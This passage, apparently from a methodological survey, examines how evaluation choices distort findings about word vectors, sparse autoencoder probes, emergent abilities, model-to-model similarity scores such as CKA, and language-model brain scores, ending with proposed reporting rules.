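The gap between dense and sparse vectors also depends on the list of possible answers. Levy and Goldberg tested a rule that ranks answers by how nearly parallel their offset is to the example's, ignoring how far apart the words are. On the Google questions, where the answer could be any word in the vocabulary, this rule scored 14.5 per cent with dense vectors and 0.8 per cent with sparse ones. On another test, with only a short list of word pairs to rank, it scored about 45 per cent with both.

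### Tuning the older method

In the same year, Marco Baroni, Georgiana Dinu and Germán Kruszewski published "Don't count, predict!", a large comparison in which learned dense vectors beat count vectors on a wide range of tests. In 2015, Levy, Goldberg and Ido Dagan attributed much of this advantage to settings that came with the newer programs, and found that the same settings also improved count vectors.

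One such setting changes how much weight rare contexts get. PMI divides by how common a context is, so rare contexts get very large values. In Levy and Goldberg's vectors, the strongest contexts that "queen" and "king" shared were mostly names of little-known monarchs. When word2vec draws random contexts during training, it raises each context's count to the power 0.75. Suppose there are only two contexts, with counts of 1 and 9,999. The adjustment changes the counts to 1 and about 1,000, so the rare context's share rises from 0.0001 to about 0.001. Using the adjusted share in the PMI formula lowers the rare context's PMI by log 10, or about 2.3.

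Levy, Goldberg and Dagan found mostly small differences between word2vec and count-based methods once both had access to the same kinds of settings. The differences varied by task, and no method was best overall. Their comparison included dense vectors made by compressing the counts, so a vector can be dense without being learned. Comparing word2vec with raw counts changes both properties at once.

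### One latent against one entry

With SAEs, researchers compare a language model's dense vector with the latents an SAE computes from it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for SAEs that many later papers use. One test, sparse probing, uses the k latents whose average activity differs most between examples with and without a concept. The main results use a single latent.

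All the SAEs clearly beat a baseline that used the same number of entries from the model's own vector. The baseline scored 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Limiting each side to one unit puts the dense vector at a disadvantage. Suppose a concept shifts each of a dense vector's 100 entries by 0.4 standard deviations, and the noise in each entry is independent. A probe on one entry is right 58 per cent of the time, and a probe on all 100 is right 98 per cent of the time. A single latent that adds up the 100 entries also reaches 98 per cent, even though it contains no information that the dense vector lacks.

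The one-unit score measures whether a concept lines up with a single unit, which is useful if a person will read the units one by one. A one-latent probe also has little capacity to memorise labels, so its selectivity should be high. But the score does not show that the SAE detects concepts better than its input vector does.

A large SAE also has more units that could match by chance. Suppose every unit is noise and a researcher keeps the one that best classifies 100 balanced examples. The best of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 entries will classify about 67 correctly, and the best of 65,536 latents about 71. Both will fall to about 50 on new examples, so a held-out test set removes this advantage.

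Some latents match a concept by coincidence and still match it on new data, which may be why the frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested did almost as well as trained ones on sparse probing. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a stricter filter by comparing each latent with a knockoff, a synthetic copy that keeps the latents' correlations with one another but has no further connection to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its knockoff. About a quarter of the highly active latents in one layer passed, and the rest appeared to be noise or spurious correlations.

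### Probes that can use the whole vector

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) removed the limit on the dense probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's vector at the last token of each text. The dense probes used five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs of three sizes.

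Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best validation score, and then measures it on test data. When SAE probes were available, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without them. SAE probes did not help on average when training data were scarce, when one answer was rare, or when some labels were wrong. They also often did worse than logistic regression on data that differed from the training set.

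This procedure could put SAEs at a disadvantage. With several SAE probes, there were several chances for one to get a high validation score by luck, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE. When there were very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, so the tie rule often determined which method was chosen. However, the dense probes still performed better when the researchers compared the methods directly, without this selection step.

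An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological weapons. It took the largest value of each latent and each dense vector entry across the whole text, rather than using only the last token. This suited only the latents, because a latent is usually zero and its largest value shows whether it was ever active. Dense entries are non-zero on nearly every token, so their largest values may have nothing to do with the concept.

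Kantamneni and colleagues built a better dense baseline, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token and takes the weighted average of its readings. The table shows how often SAE probes beat dense probes as the inputs changed.

| SAE probe reads | Dense probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Largest value across tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of these does better in validation | Last token or learned weighting, whichever does better in validation | 8.7% |

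More than half of the SAE wins in the middle row disappeared once the dense probe could also read the whole text. Someone who saw only that row could conclude that SAEs have a useful niche. The percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60 datasets.

Other studies have reported better results for SAE probes. Jack Gallifant and colleagues (2025), for example, used all the latents at once and compared them with a dense probe on the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that such results need not contradict Kantamneni's, because the studies differ in their latents, classifiers, baselines and methods of combining tokens.

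### Tests on unfamiliar data

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from a test of whether probes generalise better when they use a few clear concepts instead of thousands of raw numbers. Using few concepts might help because it leaves a probe fewer accidental patterns to learn. The researchers trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on requests from other sources, some disguised with tricks absent from the training data.

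A dense linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar requests. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on a larger number of latents were nearly perfect on new requests of the familiar kind but fell behind on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The test set strongly affected how much the SAE seemed to lose. Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions and compared it with a probe trained on the original vectors. The AUROC of the probe trained on reconstructions was 0.002 lower on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

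Kantamneni and colleagues found a simple example of the same problem. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text, with an AUROC of 0.999. When they translated the text into French, the latent's AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase. Nothing in its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", indicated that it worked only in some languages.

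Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed DeepMind's conclusion. He argued that even an SAE that split a model's vectors perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers benefit from using few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right ones. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the relevant concept, or that "harmful intent" is not a single concept in the model.

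Synthetic data can separate these explanations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests detection of the same features used to generate its data, so the concepts certainly exist. Linear probes trained on labels reached an average F1 of 0.974, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. At least some of the gap can therefore come from the SAE itself, although the labels also give the probes an advantage, since SAEs learn their directions without them.

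### Rankings among SAEs in 2026

Newer SAE designs have not clearly changed the result. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) presents a design that beats the available alternatives on SAEBench's original probing test, whose tasks come from five datasets. On Kantamneni's 113 tasks, it beats them only marginally. Reporting only the original test would make the new design look much better.

The number of latents also has a large effect. In one result from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), using five latents instead of one raised the average AUROC over the 113 tasks from 0.791 to 0.859.

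*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench's measures by running each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With one latent, two SAEs had to differ by at least 0.035 on the original test for a single run of each to reliably separate them. A difference of 0.004 was enough on the 113-task version, which was the most reliable measure in the audit.

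Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE design, each trained with three random seeds. On the original one-latent test, a different variant scored best with each seed. The rankings with one latent and with ten latents had a correlation of −0.4, so a researcher could reverse much of the order by changing the number of latents. The measures agreed much better when the SAEs differed greatly in design.

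### Averaging over latents or over activity

Auto-interpretability scores can make a mostly dense representation look sparse and readable. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme SAE in which a small group of latents does nearly all the reconstruction and every other latent responds only to one pair of adjacent tokens. Suppose this SAE has 100,000 latents, and the small group consists of 3,000 unreadable latents that are active on every token. About one of the other 97,000 latents is also active on each token. If a readable latent scores 1 and an unreadable one scores 0, the average score over all latents is 0.97.

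If each latent instead counts in proportion to how often it is active, the score is 1/3,001, or about 0.0003. The first average describes a latent drawn at random from the SAE, while the second describes one that someone would see active on ordinary text. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both.

### What sparse latents still offer

Latents can reveal dataset flaws that a classifier's score would not show. In an early version of DeepMind's experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so any probe could have used punctuation instead of intent. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, so the SAE probably helped the dense probe generalise.

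Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that was active on many sentences labelled as grammatical in a standard dataset, including "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models then judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. But the researchers found similar errors by checking where ordinary logistic regression disagreed most confidently with the labels. Latents still have the advantage of giving several separate leads, often with descriptions already written, whereas a dense probe gives one direction.

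Marks sees more promise for latents when researchers cannot collect labels that isolate the concept they want to remove. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues started with a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from gender. They removed latents that appeared to represent gender, without using any gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Latents could still plausibly help with a concept that no list of words can capture, but a convincing test would need to use such a concept.

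### Whole answers and partial credit

All-or-nothing scores can exaggerate differences between any two systems, dense or sparse. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
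| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.9, accuracy on whole answers more than triples. A model that improves steadily can therefore seem to acquire an ability suddenly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the improvement looked much smoother. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing suitable metrics.

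Small test sets add to the effect. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. With that score, it looks the same as a model with no ability at all, and the first model to score above zero appears to have gained a new ability.

A jump in whole-answer accuracy is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a network, but it is not evidence against one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that emergence "evaporates" under other metrics, and questions the strict threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence across a large benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed that some sudden changes could be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts their call for continuous measurements and still reports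 abrupt changes in small models.

Scoring the whole answer is right for some purposes, because a multiplication with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong token may not run. Partial credit can also hide an important difference between models. Suppose one model gets all ten tokens right on 80 per cent of questions and none right on the rest, while another gets exactly eight right on every question. Both score 0.8 per token, but the first answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and the second answers none.

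### Scoring only the nearest word

Standard analogy tests are all-or-nothing too, because they give credit only if the correct word ranks first. A dense representation that ranks the correct word first on half the questions and 1,000th on the other half would score 50%, while a sparse one that always ranks it second would score zero.

| Measure | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word ranks first | 50% | 0% |
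| Correct word is in the top five | 50% | 100% |
| Average of 1/rank | 0.5005 | 0.5 |

Depending on the measure, the dense representation scores 50 points higher than the sparse one, 50 points lower, or about the same. A search engine that shows five results would do better with the sparse representation, while a program that acts on a single answer would need the dense one.

The threshold can also make a gradual change in geometry look abrupt. Without the exclusion rule, a solver needs a cosine above 0.5 between two equally long offsets to answer "queen" rather than "king". If training slowly raises the cosine from 0.4 to 0.6, the answer can switch suddenly when the cosine passes 0.5.

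Levy and Goldberg's results show that scoring only the top-ranked answer can hide differences between dense and sparse vectors. With 3CosMul, the two differed by only 1.5 points on the Google set, yet on 21 per cent of the questions one was right and the other wrong. On questions about the past tense, the sparse vectors answered "who" 138 times and "and" 49 times, which together made up 23 per cent of their errors there. The dense vectors never gave either answer. Both kinds often found the right verb in the wrong form, a mistake that would earn partial credit under a scheme that still gave none for "who".

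## Similarity scores between models, and between models and brains

Researchers also compare whole networks with one another and with recordings of brain activity to see whether they arrange the same items in similar ways. The networks usually differ in width (the number of values in each vector) and depth (the number of layers). Either difference can raise a similarity score even when two networks have nothing in common.

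### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are shadows of the same world, and more capable models recover more of that world.

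Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose every photograph and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event. Some training methods learn which observations occur together, and the dot products of the resulting vectors equal the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which also explains many word analogies, plus a constant. Two events occur together equally often whether we photograph or describe them, so an image model and a text model should learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the argument does not strictly apply to them. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions brought the two kinds of model closer together.

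Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more benchmark tasks had representations more similar to one another. In another test, they ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the captions through language models. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models, but the similarity reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether 0.16 means poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

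An appendix describes several choices behind that score. The researchers first tried a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which showed only "a very weak trend", and then chose one based on nearest neighbours. They averaged each language model's vectors over all the tokens in a caption, because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Each choice is defensible, but the first two appear to have depended on the results.

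### Two measures of similarity

To calculate CKA, researchers put each model's vectors in a matrix with one row per item, then subtract each column's average. For the resulting matrices X and Y,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another way to get the same number is to list, for each model, the dot product of every item with every item, including itself. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two lists. It is 1 if the dot products match up to a constant factor.

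Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the k items closest to each item. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two models,

overlap = average over all items of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

An item whose ten nearest neighbours in one model include four of its ten nearest in the other contributes 0.4.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two models each represent six words by a single number:

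| | cat | dog | car | truck | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour overlap at k = 1 is 1. The CKA is only 0.25 because vehicles lie between animals and fruit in model A, while animals lie between vehicles and fruit in model B.

### Wider vectors look more alike

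In a finite sample, two unrelated features rarely have a covariance of exactly zero. If each has a variance of 1, the square of their sample covariance averages 1/(n − 1) over n items. Models with d_x and d_y numbers per vector have d_x × d_y pairs of features, so the expected sum of these squares is

d_x d_y / (n − 1)

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call this sum the interaction energy in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It is the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant factor that cancels. With 1,024 items and 1,024 numbers per vector in each model, it averages about 1,025 even if the models are unrelated. The denominator also grows with vector width, but too slowly to offset the growth in the numerator. If both models' vectors consist of independent, normally distributed numbers and have the same width d, CKA over n items is about d/(n + d).

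Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest in the other, where n is the number of items. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01, whatever the models' width.

| Numbers per vector | CKA of unrelated models | Neighbour overlap of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
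| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real networks concentrate their variance in fewer directions. This lowers the chance level of CKA, but the chance level still rises with width. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models that differed from others in their family only in width. The score that unrelated vectors could reach correlated at 0.88 with the two models' combined width.

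Width also inflates CKA between models that are partly similar. Suppose two models have 4,096 numbers per vector and a true CKA (the value unlimited data would give) of 0.25. With 1,024 items, their measured CKA would be about 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the true similarity.

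Some measures that use all the distances avoid this problem. Representational similarity analysis ranks the distances between items in each model and correlates the two rankings. In simulations with unrelated vectors, the correlation stayed near zero at every width.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two models should match, so they often compare them all and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 have 2,304. If the scores of unrelated layers have a mean of μ and a spread of σ, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

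μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. This limit holds even if neighbouring layers have similar scores. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the maximum would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.5 for 2,304.

Deeper models therefore have more chances to get a high score by luck. Larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, so a graph of CKA against model size can rise for both reasons even if the models' representations aren't converging.

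### Calibrating the maximum

Gröger and colleagues correct for these effects by comparing each score with the scores of mismatched items:

1. Shuffle one model's rows, so that each image is paired with some other image's caption.
2. Recalculate the similarity, and repeat with 200 to 500 different shuffles.
3. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
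4. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if it is below the threshold.

In the example with a measured CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of about 0.80, the calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.25, which is the true value. A score of 1 stays at 1. The same shuffles give a permutation p-value.

If the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, each shuffled score must also be the best of those pairs. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all of a model's layers at once, recalculate the score for every pair and keep the maximum. They set the threshold from these maxima. In a simulation with unrelated models, calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best still gave scores that rose with the number of layers, while the full procedure did not.

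### Trends that vanish and trends that remain

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language models' capability and their similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
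| CKA with an estimator that corrects for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The trends weaken or disappear in the first three measures, which depend on the overall arrangement of the items, but hardly change in neighbour overlap. Comparisons of videos with text showed a similar pattern.

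They conclude that there is little evidence of global convergence. The corrected estimator's correlation of −0.01 fits that conclusion better than linear CKA's, which is still a moderate 0.45. Calibration is meant to remove the same bias from both versions, so this difference suggests that the answer still depends partly on the estimator. Although the trends weakened, all 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

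The correction barely weakens the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap. Their score of 0.16 means that an image and its caption share on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of ten for one pair of unrelated layers. Choosing the best layers raises the chance level somewhat, but 0.16 is still well above it, even though more than eight of the ten neighbours differ on average.

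Another test used a version of CKA that counts two items as similar only if they are extremely close. Raw scores were near 1.0 because each item was similar only to itself in every model, which makes any two models look identical. Calibrated scores were near zero. Gröger and colleagues infer that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods.

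Shuffling the captions tests only whether there is any relationship. Two models that only sorted items into the same few broad topics would pass, but they would hardly share a model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection from the philosophy of mind. A vector that appears both for horses and for cows seen in the dark could mean "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark", and measures based on covariance cannot distinguish the two meanings.

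### Neighbours, distances and spanning trees

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. A difference between their results could therefore come from the scale (local or global) or from the kind of agreement required (the same neighbours or similar distances).

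To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They chose the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. They then made a second version of each measure, in which a shared link counts for less if its lengths differ:

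| | Which items are linked | Linked items must also have similar distances |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Neighbour overlap | Neighbour overlap weighted by distance agreement |
| **Global** | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap weighted by distance agreement |

If D_X and D_Y are a link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, its weight is

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t)

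A smaller t makes the test stricter. The last two columns below show how much of the unweighted score remained, on average, after calibration of the maximum.

| t | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Local score retained | Global score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Without weights, both measures generally rose with model capability, and all 204 pairs were significant on both. Requiring similar distances weakened the local and global scores by nearly the same amount and flattened their trends. This suggests that the kind of agreement matters more than the scale. The local and global results diverged only under very strict tests. At t = 0.0001, 89.7 per cent of pairs were still significant locally and 40.2 per cent globally. You and colleagues found the same pattern with another definition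 of distance and with 143 pairs of video and text models.

However, most of the tree is local. It always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour, so more than half of its links are of this kind. In the six-word example, models A and B share three of five links, a score of 0.6. The shared links join cat to dog, car to truck and apple to pear, while the two links that show how the groups are arranged differ between the models. The correlation of 0.968 between neighbour overlap and tree overlap across the 204 pairs is therefore partly a result of how the tree is constructed. Scoring only the links between distant groups would test global structure better. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

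The results for distances also depend on what counts as agreement. The scores at t = 1 and t = 0.1 are roughly what we would expect if shared links typically differed in length by 10 to 20 per cent. That is close agreement for some purposes, but distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

### Brain scores

Huh and colleagues also cite similarities between models and brains in support of their hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from this that if brains share the representation that models are converging on, whatever drives the convergence should also make models more similar to brains.

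Researchers usually measure the similarity between a language model and the brain with a brain score. They record brain activity while people read or listen to text, and give the model the same text. They then train a linear regression to predict the activity at each recording site from the model's vectors, and test it on held-out data.

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues calculated brain scores for 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest. On one dataset, it accounted for all the variance that was not noise. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain may be optimised to predict the next word, as GPT-2 is. Models with random weights also scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like.

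### Shuffled and contiguous splits

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets. They focused on two experiments in which people read passages of three or four sentences while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked changes in blood oxygen in their brains. The scanner took one image per sentence.

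Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test data, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. This is a problem because brain recordings change slowly. Suppose one site averages 0 over the experiment but reads 4.0, 4.2 and 3.9 during three sentences of a passage. It will probably read about 4 during the fourth sentence, whatever its content. A regression that can identify the passage will predict that reading correctly. A contiguous split keeps each passage entirely in either the training or the test data, so identifying the passage no longer helps.

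The choice of split largely reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers scored best with shuffled data, while the middle layers scored best with contiguous data. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second. A researcher who used the shuffled scores to decide which layer processes language most like the brain would have picked one of the layers that scored worst with contiguous data.

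To test how much the leak could raise scores, Feghhi and colleagues built a feature with no information about language. Each sentence's vector has its largest value in its own position, smaller values in the positions of nearby sentences from the same passage, and zeros everywhere else. With shuffled data, this feature scored higher than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It also accounted for most of the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

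| Recordings | Correlation of layer scores between the two splits | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the timing feature accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, first reading experiment | −0.929 | 81.5% |
| fMRI, second reading experiment | −0.764 | 62.7% |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | 0.622 | 56.8% |

The electrode recordings, from people reading single sentences, were affected less, perhaps because electrical signals change faster than blood oxygen. The third dataset, fMRI from people listening to stories, was affected most. With shuffled data, the timing feature explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL, and with contiguous data, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

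*LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for such studies, reports the same problem in two other fMRI datasets. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous blocks, and removing the samples at the edges of each block lowered scores further.

Hadidi, Feghhi and Song extended the reanalysis to many more models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026). With contiguous splits and a standard form of regression, the main findings of Schrimpf and colleagues about trained models did not replicate. Models that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, no longer predicted brain activity better than other kinds, and a model's skill at predicting the next word no longer reliably correlated with its brain score. The researchers identified eight studies that had shuffled their data, only one of which clearly reported doing so. They add that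 many other studies in the field avoid these problems.

### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Contiguous splits remove the leak, but a high brain score may still come from simple properties of the text. Feghhi and colleagues therefore compared GPT2-XL with a series of simpler features, starting with each sentence's length and its position in the passage. The table shows the percentage of variance explained in held-out passages.

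| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Sentence length and position | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| The same plus word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| The same plus word senses and syntax | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| All of these plus GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

In the second experiment, length, position and word embeddings together beat GPT2-XL, even though these features use context only to work out what pronouns refer to. When Feghhi and colleagues chose the best combination of features for each recording site, these three accounted for 81 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 90 per cent in the second. Adding word senses and syntax raised these figures to 90 and 98 per cent.

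Sentence length and position alone accounted for nearly all of what GPT2-XL with random weights explained in the brain recordings. The researchers summed the vectors of each sentence's tokens. An untrained network adds a small positive amount to every token's vector, so the sum grows with the number of words. It also adds the same random vector to every token in a given position, which makes sentences from the same part of a passage look alike. The untrained model can therefore match the recordings without any brain-like computation. Earlier studies of these recordings used only the last token's vector, so length may have contributed less to their scores.

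### Evidence that training improves the fit

The same results show that training does help. Length and position predicted the recordings better than the untrained GPT2-XL did, and the trained model did better still. Its score was more than twice that of length and position in the first experiment, but only about a fifth higher in the second.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. Brain scores rose mainly as the models learned the rules of language, and were less closely related to their ability to use language for reasoning or world knowledge. The paper's project page shows how one model's score changed over training when tested on a story kept entirely out of the regression's training data, which prevents the leak between training and test data that shuffling causes.

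A more specific correspondence between language models and brains also depends on training. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (2024) related how well each of BERT's attention heads predicts grammatical dependencies to how well it predicts activity in the brain's language areas. The relationship disappeared in a BERT with random weights, so neither the architecture nor the text alone can explain it.

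*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares models trained on human language with three similar transformers trained on other data, and finds that the correlations with brain activity are specific to the models trained on human language. It also finds that these correlations require information about position, so the simple explanation that Feghhi and colleagues propose remains possible.

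Evidence about model size is harder to interpret. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that brain scores rise with model size and with the amount of preceding text a model can use. So does a second score, which measures whether successive layers match successive moments of brain activity. The two scores correlate at 0.54. However, the analysis uses each model's maximum brain score, and larger models usually have more layers over which to take that maximum.

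Researchers can also train a model directly to resemble brain recordings. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, raised a language model's similarity to fMRI responses from 0.10 to 0.34 this way. Noise in the recordings limited the attainable score to about 0.54. But when Rahbar broke the correspondence between the training targets and the brain responses, the score still reached 0.31, so seven-eighths of the improvement did not require the correct brain data. Rahbar also shows that the expected similarity between a shuffled target and the real one is about the target's rank (the number of independent directions it spans) divided by the number of sentences. As with CKA, chance alone can produce a higher score when there are more dimensions and fewer items. Researchers can calculate this chance score before training.

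Brain scores may also be too coarse to distinguish good models of the brain from poor ones. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes a stricter test for models of vision. A model that matches one visual area should also resemble the other areas to the same degree as that area does. These patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models with nearly equal scores for an area also differed sharply on this test.

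## Reporting rules that expose evaluation choices

Readers can discover a hidden evaluation choice only if someone reports it or reruns the measurement without it. Several researchers who uncovered such choices later proposed rules to make them visible in every paper.

### Six rules

| Rule | Proposed by | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Report the score without the default restriction, and next to trivial baselines | Linzen, for the baselines | Accuracy on analogies falls from 74% to 21% when the solver may return the question's words |
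| When citing the Nth answer, show all N | Nissim and colleagues | One supposedly biased answer ranked 7,172nd on average |
| Pair a probe's accuracy with a matched control | Hewitt and Liang | A probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones |
| State how you drew the examples and what you filtered out | No single paper, though Kissane and colleagues and others do it | The 82% of active latents that looked interpretable were 62% of all latents |
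| Score random or frozen versions on the same metrics | Korznikov and colleagues | Partly frozen SAEs nearly match trained ones on some tests |
| Put every null model through the selection step | Gröger and colleagues | The best similarity score rises with the number of layers compared |

Linzen asked in particular for ONLY-B, the baseline that ignores the example pair, and warned against reporting a single average over the Google test set, because its categories differ so much in size. Publishing the unrestricted score goes beyond Linzen's proposal, and that score needs an explanation because the unrestricted test is unreasonably hard.

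A matched control gets the same treatment as the real probe and targets a shortcut the probe could plausibly take. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave their control probes the same architecture, data split and penalty on large weights as the real ones. When two labels coincide in the training data, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the researcher instead needs examples on which the labels differ.

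In a short protocol in an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a new SAE score it and all three frozen baselines on the metrics they use to argue that it learned meaningful features. Researchers should repeat this with several random seeds where feasible, and interpret the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each metric instead of giving an overall pass or fail.

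*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the most general procedure for the selection step, which is to run the entire method, including any choice of layer, on each null network and score the resulting explanation.

### Where the measurement takes place

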